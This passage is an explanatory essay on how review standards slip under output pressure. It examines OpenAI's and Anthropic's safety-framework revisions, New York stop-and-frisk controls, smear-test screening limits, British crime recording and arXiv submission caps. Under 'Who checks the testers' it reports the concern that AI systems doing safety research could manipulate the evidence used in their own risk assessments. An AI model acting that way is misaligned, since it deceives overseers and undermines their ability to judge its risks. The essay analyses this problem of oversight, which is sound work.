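Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a new version of its rules for the most severe risks. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The Decoder notes a further condition that overall risk must not increase.

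The formula for a decision threshold shows why a company might want such a clause. Suppose releasing a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. The company should then be at least 90% sure that its model is safe before releasing it. If a rival has already released a similar system, people who want to misuse such a system can use the rival's, so a second release may add only a third as much harm, which would lower the threshold to 75%.

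If each company counts only the harm its own release adds, the public can end up worse off even when every company calculates correctly, because the second release gives a third company the same excuse. A company may also be too quick to believe that its rival's model is as dangerous as its own, because that lets it release sooner. If OpenAI announces an adjustment, as it has promised to, others could at least dispute the comparison.

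Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, describe two further changes. OpenAI had said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, but it would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards. How much this loosens the standard depends on the safeguards, since a model with dangerous abilities may pose little danger if they work. OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and planned to rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring after release.

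Critics attributed the changes to commercial pressure. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competition, not safety, governed the company's decisions. But an AI safety researcher unaffiliated with OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the change on persuasion was reasonable, because that risk is hard to test in advance and vaguer than the risk of a biological attack. Others praised the framework's clearer categories. The timing is consistent with Marcus's view, but neither it nor the framework's text shows what motivated the people who wrote the framework.

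Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the new framework no longer required safety tests of models that had received extra training. If the Financial Times was right that OpenAI had already stopped doing such tests on its newest models, the practice changed before the rule did. This could have happened because the practice drifted and the rule change then made the drift official, or because staff decided that the tests were of little use and later updated the document. Dated internal records of why each test was skipped would help to distinguish between these explanations.

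OpenAI has since added a document covering its legal duties in California and the European Union. In May 2026, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### Revisions with reasons

Anthropic has changed its own rules more often, and it publishes a list of the changes. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer contains that unconditional promise. The table gives some of the revisions and Anthropic's reasons:

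| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months of improvements to a model, instead of every three | The faster pace had crowded out more thorough testing |
| May 2025 | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model would not add much to the risks concerned |
| February 2026 | Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry | If one company pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace |
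| July 2026 | Faster AI research does not count as crossing a threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration |

These are rule changes, not threshold drift. But all four reduced Anthropic's obligations in some respect, so the stated reasons may be convenient ones, and readers need to judge each argument separately.

The 2024 change is the clearest case of throughput pressure in safety testing. Anthropic found that the three-month schedule "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over better ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this, because it is easier to see whether a test took place than whether it was any good. Lengthening the interval was a sensible remedy. It also meant that a model could improve for longer before anyone tested it thoroughly, although sufficient growth in the model's effective computing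 power could still trigger earlier tests.

The July 2026 revision narrowed the definition of a threshold that Anthropic was approaching. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. If Anthropic had narrowed the definition to avoid meeting the threshold, it would probably not have declared it met four months later on the basis of a forecast.

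The February change was the largest. Anthropic now promises to delay a very capable model when the company has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe. It makes no such promise when a rival is close behind and careless, which is when the pressure to release is strongest. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

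Anthropic argues that the old promise could have made the world less safe, because if it stopped and careless companies did not, it would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. This may be correct, but OpenAI's clause relies on the same argument about added harm, which has the same weakness when several companies use it at once. Anthropic's policy does add a procedural threshold. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company must explain it in a published report and get approval from its board and a separate body of trustees.

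A company under commercial pressure can instead tighten its threshold, at least for a time. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, had advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A pause of a few days is too short to show whether it would. Anthropic's response if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime will be more informative.

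### Who checks the testers

Companies make most of these judgements themselves. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of its policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company also grades its own progress on safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met its goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as outside hackers do. It compared an automated system's results with those of its own reward programmes for outsiders. Anthropic chose both the goal and the test, though the dated archive makes it harder to lower a goal quietly.

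Automation adds another difficulty because the AI being tested may do some of the testing. According to the policy, AI systems might eventually carry out much of the research behind risk assessments and be capable of manipulating the evidence. The policy recommends "very high evidentiary standards" at that point. Meeting those standards would take time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to automate testing.

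The policy calls for an independent review of Anthropic's compliance about once a year. Reviewers check procedures, not outcomes, so they could confirm that the company published a risk report on time without assessing whether its conclusion was right. The policy requires a fuller review, in which outsiders publish their disagreements with the report itself, only when a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic's November declaration concerned future models, so it is unclear whether it triggers this requirement. The trustees can also ask for a review at any time.

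Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, under a plan to give them access similar to an employee's. Amodei, the company's chief executive, also wants laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and limits on speed. Besides reading finished reports, evaluators inside the company could record which tests staff had planned, which they dropped as the release date approached, and who agreed to drop them.

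## Controls that held and controls that gave way

It is too early to tell whether outside evaluators working inside an AI company can hold back a rushed release. Police forces, laboratories and banks have tried similar controls for longer. Each can be judged by whether the standard of evidence held while demand for output stayed high. If demand fell at the same time, the standard might have recovered without the control.

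### A written reason for every stop

In the 2000s the New York police came to treat street stops as a measure of an officer's productivity, and many officers said that reporting too few could harm their careers. Stops grew sevenfold between 2002 and 2011, to nearly 700,000 a year. Officers recorded each one on a form that was mostly check boxes. They were also supposed to write the details in a notebook, but nobody required them to hand the notes in.

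On March 5, 2013, the chief of patrol ordered officers to write out why they had stopped each person and to give a copy to a supervisor at the end of the shift. Officers probably did not expect the order, because lawyers in the *Floyd* case, who had sought almost the same change for ten years, had asked the court for it only the day before. Mummolo, in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (2018), used the sudden change as a natural experiment, analyzing about 830,000 stops made from 2008 to 2015 on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon.

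For years, officers had found a weapon in about 3.5% of these stops. On the day of the order, that share jumped by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The jump was 1 to 3 points in models that use all eight years and allow for existing trends. Officers made fewer weapon stops, by as many as 120 a day in some estimates, but the number of weapons they found each day did not measurably change.

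Suppose officers made 1,000 of these stops and found 35 weapons. If the share of stops that turned up a weapon then rose to 5.5% and officers still found 35, they were now making about 640 stops. The 360 stops they gave up would have turned up no weapons, a marginal precision of zero. The true marginal precision may be a little higher, since the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small drop in weapons found.

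A higher success rate does not always mean a higher threshold, because the mix of people on the street can change. That mix is unlikely to have changed overnight, though, and Mummolo also tested whether officers had manipulated the records. If they had relabelled weapon stops that found nothing as stops for other crimes, those other categories should have grown, but all of them shrank. Officers might instead have left unsuccessful stops unreported, but the result was nearly the same among uniformed officers, who run the greatest risk in hiding a stop because the person they stopped can identify them and complain.

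Relaxed demand is a more serious rival explanation. Weapon stops had already dropped sharply in 2012, possibly because supervisors were asking for fewer as public criticism grew, but the share that found weapons stayed about the same. Mummolo infers that removing the alleged quota would not have been enough without the new order. If so, the officers' threshold did not recover when the reward weakened, which fits Vaughan's account of normalised standards better than the reward model. This is only suggestive, because nobody has established how far supervisors relaxed their demands.

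Mummolo also interviewed six officers, several of whom said the order made them expect punishment for a bad stop. "They're really watching us now," one remembered thinking. The order raised the standard at once, with no sign that demand changed that day, though demand may already have been below its peak. Only the immediate effect is well established. The share of stops that found weapons kept rising until the end of 2015, but by then the city had lost the *Floyd* case and had a new mayor and police commissioner.

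### New York's supervisors twelve years later

Supervisors in New York still review officers' stops, and the court-appointed monitor checks a sample of the same stops. Denerstein (2026), in *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD’s Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices*, gives the monitor's results for the last three months of 2025 beside those of three sets of police reviewers:

| Share judged unlawful by | Stops | Frisks | Searches |
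|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' own supervisors | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Inspectors within each command | 7% | 16% | 11% |
| The department's audit section | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| The court's monitor | 9% | 24% | 25% |

The supervisors, who work most closely with the officers, found the fewest problems. On stops, the gap between them and the monitor was ten points in the first half of 2025 and seven at the end of the year. The later sample had only 405 stops, so the narrower gap is not good evidence of improvement. Denerstein sees no meaningful progress.

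The standard for stops has not clearly fallen. The monitor judged between 86% and 94% of reported stops lawful in every quarter from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, with no obvious trend. Reported stops rose by nearly half in 2024, to 25,386, according to the Community Service Society's *NYPD's Bad Habit*. Part of that rise may come from better reporting. The NYPD Monitor (2026) estimates that officers failed to report 40% of their stops in 2022 and 18% in 2025. Even so, more than 5,500 stops in 2025 had no written reason for a supervisor to read.

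Officers who make unlawful stops and supervisors who approve them have faced few serious consequences. In the first half of 2025, the department's own auditors identified 305 unlawful stops. *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (Denerstein, 2026) reports that commands did nothing about 97 of them and rejected the auditors' finding in another 29. Commands issued formal discipline in eight cases, and most of the rest ended in instructions to the officer.

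The department holds meetings called ComplianceStat, modelled on CompStat, at which commanders have to explain unlawful and unreported stops. Senior officers summoned the commanders of southern Brooklyn in December 2024 and again in January 2025. The commanders had responded to failures mostly with instruction and retraining, and the failures continued. Before a third meeting in March, they disciplined or reassigned people who had failed repeatedly, and one command disbanded a team. Reviewers of police video then found that only two encounters, or 1%, lacked a required form. By January 2026 the commanders were back for a fourth meeting, and they had stopped disciplining people who failed repeatedly.

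The forms and the meetings stayed the same, so the penalties are the most likely reason for the improvement. But the evidence is thin, because each review covered only about four weeks, the commanders knew that another review was coming, and the 1% figure measures missing paperwork, not unlawful stops.

### A daily limit on smear tests

Screeners in medical laboratories examine smear tests, which are slides of cells from the cervix, for signs of cancer or its early stages. Most slides are normal, and calling a slide normal takes the least time, so rushing leads screeners to miss disease.

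After scandals over rushed tests, US rules under a 1988 law limited each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours. As quoted in Roberson (2012), the rule makes 100 an "absolute maximum" and forbids laboratories from using it as a performance target. A supervisor sets each screener's individual limit based on their accuracy and reassesses it at least every six months.

The rules changed when machines began selecting what screeners looked at. In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, where the cells look most suspicious. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in any of them, she can sign the slide off as negative. Otherwise she has to examine the whole slide. The FDA allowed 200 slides a day with the machine. Part of the evidence was a trial in which the fastest screener averaged 230 slides a day, a figure the trial's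 analysts had scaled up to eight hours from workdays of only four and a half.

CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that regulators decided in 2010 to count a slide as half if the screener looks only at the selected fields, and as one and a half if she then examines the whole slide. The daily limit remained 100 on this count, so a screener who fully examines a fifth of her slides may do 143 a day, and one who fully examines 3%, the lowest rate in published studies, may do 189. The weights make some sense because a full examination takes longer, but they also mean that a screener may do more slides if she examines fewer of them fully.

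Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested what happens as screeners speed up in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*. Three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory used the machine for eight weeks, first at their normal pace, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally with individual targets about 15% above that second pace. Their colleagues re-read every slide.

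| | Normal pace | With a target |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The researchers had told the screeners that the target was an expectation and not a quota, but the screeners treated it as a quota, and two used timers to keep pace. In interviews afterwards, they said they had begun to ignore subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Their results support this. Among the slides they called mildly abnormal, the share that tested positive for the virus that causes most cervical cancer rose from 48% to 59%, as one would expect if they were flagging only the clearer cases. They also said they had thought less about patients and felt guilty about it.

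The percentages are rough because the study had only three screeners and no comparison group. The rise in missed cases could be chance (p = 0.08), and the screeners found 24 cases of high-grade abnormality in the first phase and 24 in the last. The individual screeners' counts of abnormal slides in the last phase add up to 267 (8.6% of the slides), but the paper's summary gives 300 (9.7%). The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because a similar three-person experiment with a different machine also found that faster screeners missed more, according to Elsheikh (2015).

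By the official count, the three screeners' workload rose from about 66 slides a day to about 83. It never reached the legal limit of 100, but their work became less thorough. After automation, the limit no longer kept screeners to a speed at which they worked well.

A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended in 2011 that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day on the official count, and that screeners fully examine at least 15% of slides. Elsheikh (2012) told a federal advisory committee that the screening machines' most striking effect was on productivity, not the detection of disease. Roberson, speaking for the screeners' profession, wanted the rules to leave room for new technology and pointed out that the 100-slide limit predated automated screening. Standards proposed for New York State by its public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), would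 set the maximum at 80 slides.

The rules also require laboratories to re-read some slides that screeners called negative. In New York, the Wadsworth Center (2016) proposed re-reading at least 10% of them and counting these slides towards the re-reader's daily limit, so that laboratories could not add the checking to an already full day's work. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reading catches about 30% of missed cases. At that rate, re-reading a random tenth of negative slides would catch only about 3% of misses. Re-reading is mainly useful for showing a supervisor which screeners miss too much.

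None of this research compares laboratories with and without a cap, so it cannot show how many missed cancers the cap prevented. Laboratories are now adopting an AI system that shows the screener a gallery of selected cells. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, an evaluation of that system, lists staff shortages, growing volumes and short deadlines among the problems the system might relieve. Regulators again have to decide how much of a slide a gallery should count as, and this time they could first measure accuracy at several speeds.

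### Crimes that British police did not record

Police in England and Wales are supposed to record a crime when someone describes one, unless there is credible evidence that it did not happen. Full Fact's *Do a quarter of sexual offences go unrecorded?* explains that police must record the crime even if the victim will not support an investigation. The supervisor in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct who told officers to take no report from such victims would have broken this rule too.

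In 2014 the police inspectorate, HMIC, checked more than 8,000 reports from the public to the police. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* estimates that forces had failed to record 19% of crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. They missed 33% of violent crimes and 26% of sexual offences, according to Public Sector Executive. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and judged 664 of them wrong, including over 200 in rape cases. Because the inspectors started with the public's reports, they could find unrecorded crimes, which New York's auditors could not do from the police's own crime reports.

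The figures lost their official standing before the inspectors finished. According to The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog*, James Patrick, a London police officer, had claimed that forces everywhere massaged their numbers, and in January 2014 the national statistics regulator ruled that police-recorded crime no longer met its standards. A parliamentary committee also published a critical report. An advisory committee had that report and the inspectors' interim findings on its agenda in May (UK Statistics Authority (2014)).

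Inspectors later returned to individual forces and reported better recording. It is hard to say how much the loss of official status contributed, since inspectors, Parliament and the press were all pressing the police at the same time. The ruling penalised no individual officer, but it probably made honesty easier. Once everyone knew the old count was too low, a chief constable could report a rise in recorded crime without it looking like a failure. If so, the ruling worked partly by weakening the demand for low numbers, so it is a poor test of whether a standard can hold under that demand.

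### A limit on each submitter

Organisations can also limit how much work comes in. In October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI. Times Higher Education reported in November 2026 that submissions still rose from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October, an increase of about 4%. Submissions had roughly doubled over the previous two years, growing about 3% a month, so the limit produced no visible slowdown. However, one month is a short trial, and submissions might have grown faster without the limit.

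A per-person limit restrains only the most prolific submitters. It does not cap total submissions, which the moderators' workload depends on. If 1,000 people who would each have posted five papers now post two, the site receives 3,000 fewer papers from them, but 3,000 newcomers with one paper each would make up the difference. Co-authors may also be able to take turns as the submitter. Submission counts do not show whether moderators have started to accept weaker papers.

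### Signatures, warnings and cancelled tests

Human sign-off has been the weakest control in the cases with good records. For Cigna's doctors, Israeli intelligence officers and New York's police supervisors, approving took less work than objecting, and objecting delayed something their superiors wanted. A second reader can still make a difference. American patent examiners granted more applications once they could sign alone, though they also had less time, which may explain some of the increase.

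Warnings failed when the people who wanted the output could also set them aside, as the commanders did before the strike on Minab. Managers at US Bank likewise cancelled a better control, the tests of cases just below the bank's cutoff.

### What the surviving controls had in common

Several factors may explain why some controls lasted longer than others. The people applying the control may have had no stake in meeting the output target. Ignoring the control may have had serious consequences. Someone independent may have measured the results, or the organisation may have matched the workload to the time available. The table compares the cases on each point.

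| Control | Did the standard hold? | Free of the output target? | Costly to ignore? | Independent measure? | Cases matched to capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2013 order on stops | Rose at once | No | Officers thought so | Weapons found | No |
| Supervisors' review in New York, 2025 | No | No | Rarely | Yes | No |
| US Bank's tests below the cutoff | No | No | Not at the time | No | Yes, by ignoring alerts |
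| Warnings before Minab | No | No | Not at the time | No | No |
| Daily limit on smear tests | Only the number | Yes | Yes | Re-reading of some slides | Loosely |
| Strong courts in Colombia | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| British crime inspections | Improved later | Yes | To reputations | Yes | No |

An independent measure was not enough by itself. New York's monitor has published the gap between the share of stops that were lawful and the share that supervisors approved year after year, and supervisors still approve nearly everything. But without such a measure, nobody outside the department would know about the gap. The monitor's work also improved the department's own audit section, which once reported far fewer unlawful stops than the monitor did. Their findings on stops are now close, though the section still finds fewer than half as many unlawful frisks as the monitor.

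Most cases in the table fit the explanation that controls hold when the people running them are free from the target. The 2013 order is an exception, since the supervisors who read the written reasons belonged to the same chain of command that had wanted more stops. They may have behaved more like outsiders than usual because a federal trial about those stops was about to begin.

The best-supported explanation for why some controls held is that people faced penalties for ignoring them. In southern Brooklyn, the penalties changed while the forms and meetings stayed the same, and in Colombia, killings of civilians rose less where soldiers were more likely to face a working court. Still, a penalty protects only what the rule measures. Laboratories must obey the 100-slide limit, but Elsheikh's screeners could stay within that limit and still miss more disease.

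Matching cases to reviewers' capacity reduces haste but does little about quotas. A screener with enough time may still flag too many slides if her employer pays her for each one. Another danger is matching the two by ignoring cases, as US Bank did when it limited alerts to what its staff could handle and left suspicious transactions unread. It is safer to hire more reviewers or accept less output, and to do so openly.

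These explanations overlap, since the findings that lead to penalties often come from independent inspectors. A handful of cases from such different fields cannot separate them statistically. Failures may also be overrepresented, because a control that works quietly doesn't produce the records that a scandal does.

The reward model helps to explain why measuring and penalising work better together. Suppose an auditor checks a share a of all stopped payments and imposes a penalty D for each wrong one. The reviewer should now stop a payment when

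pB + λ > (1 − p)(C + aD)

The auditor's effect depends on aD, the share of cases checked multiplied by the penalty for a wrong stop, so the audit does nothing to offset the reward λ if either is zero. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 9, keeping the threshold at 90% requires aD to be ten times the reward. If the auditor checks one case in ten, the penalty must be 100 times the reward for an output. Eight disciplinary cases out of 305 unlawful stops are unlikely to come near that. Most offices would find it easier to stop rewarding each output than to build an audit strong enough to cancel the reward.

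### What the controls cost

A stricter threshold misses some true cases, but in New York the loss from giving up unlawful stops looks small. Of the 405 stops the monitor examined in late 2025, the lawful ones led to about 140 arrests and the unlawful ones to about two. This comparison makes the rule look somewhat better than it is, because many lawful stops followed an emergency call, when officers already had a description of a suspect. Among stops that officers initiated themselves, 18% of the lawful ones and 8% of the unlawful ones (the same two arrests) ended in arrest.

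The 2013 order may have had a larger downside later. Officers found far fewer weapons in the following years, and Mummolo cannot rule out that the order contributed. Homicides did not jump when the order took effect and stayed near their lowest level in decades. There is no evidence that the order narrowed racial differences in how often officers found anything during stops.

Slower screening requires more staff or longer waits for results. The Indianapolis laboratory processed about 90,000 smear tests a year. That work would take one screener about 760 days at 118 slides a day, or about 1,025 days at 88. The slower pace requires roughly one more full-time screener in a laboratory that employed ten. If a laboratory can't find anyone to hire, women wait longer for their results, including some with a disease that needs treatment.

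Penalties can lead people to hide their mistakes. An officer who expects to be punished for a bad stop can avoid making it, or can make it and not report it. New York's monitor therefore looks for unreported stops in body-camera video. This makes the control more expensive, and it still misses stops where the officer never turned the camera on.

Completing forms can also become the goal. Denerstein found that New York police commands' plans for improving their stops focused too much on switching on cameras and finishing reports on time, and too little on whether the stops were constitutional. The history of the 2013 order suggests why forms alone achieve little. Officers had been told for years to record the details of each stop, and the lawyers in *Floyd* argued that many had not done so. They became more careful when they believed that a supervisor would read what they wrote and might punish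 them for it.

AI could make written reasons an even weaker control. If the benefits office's recommender drafts a fluent justification for every payment it proposes to stop, the reviewer no longer has to think of one, and her supervisor learns little from reading it. The office would do better to require something the recommender cannot write, such as the landlord's reply.
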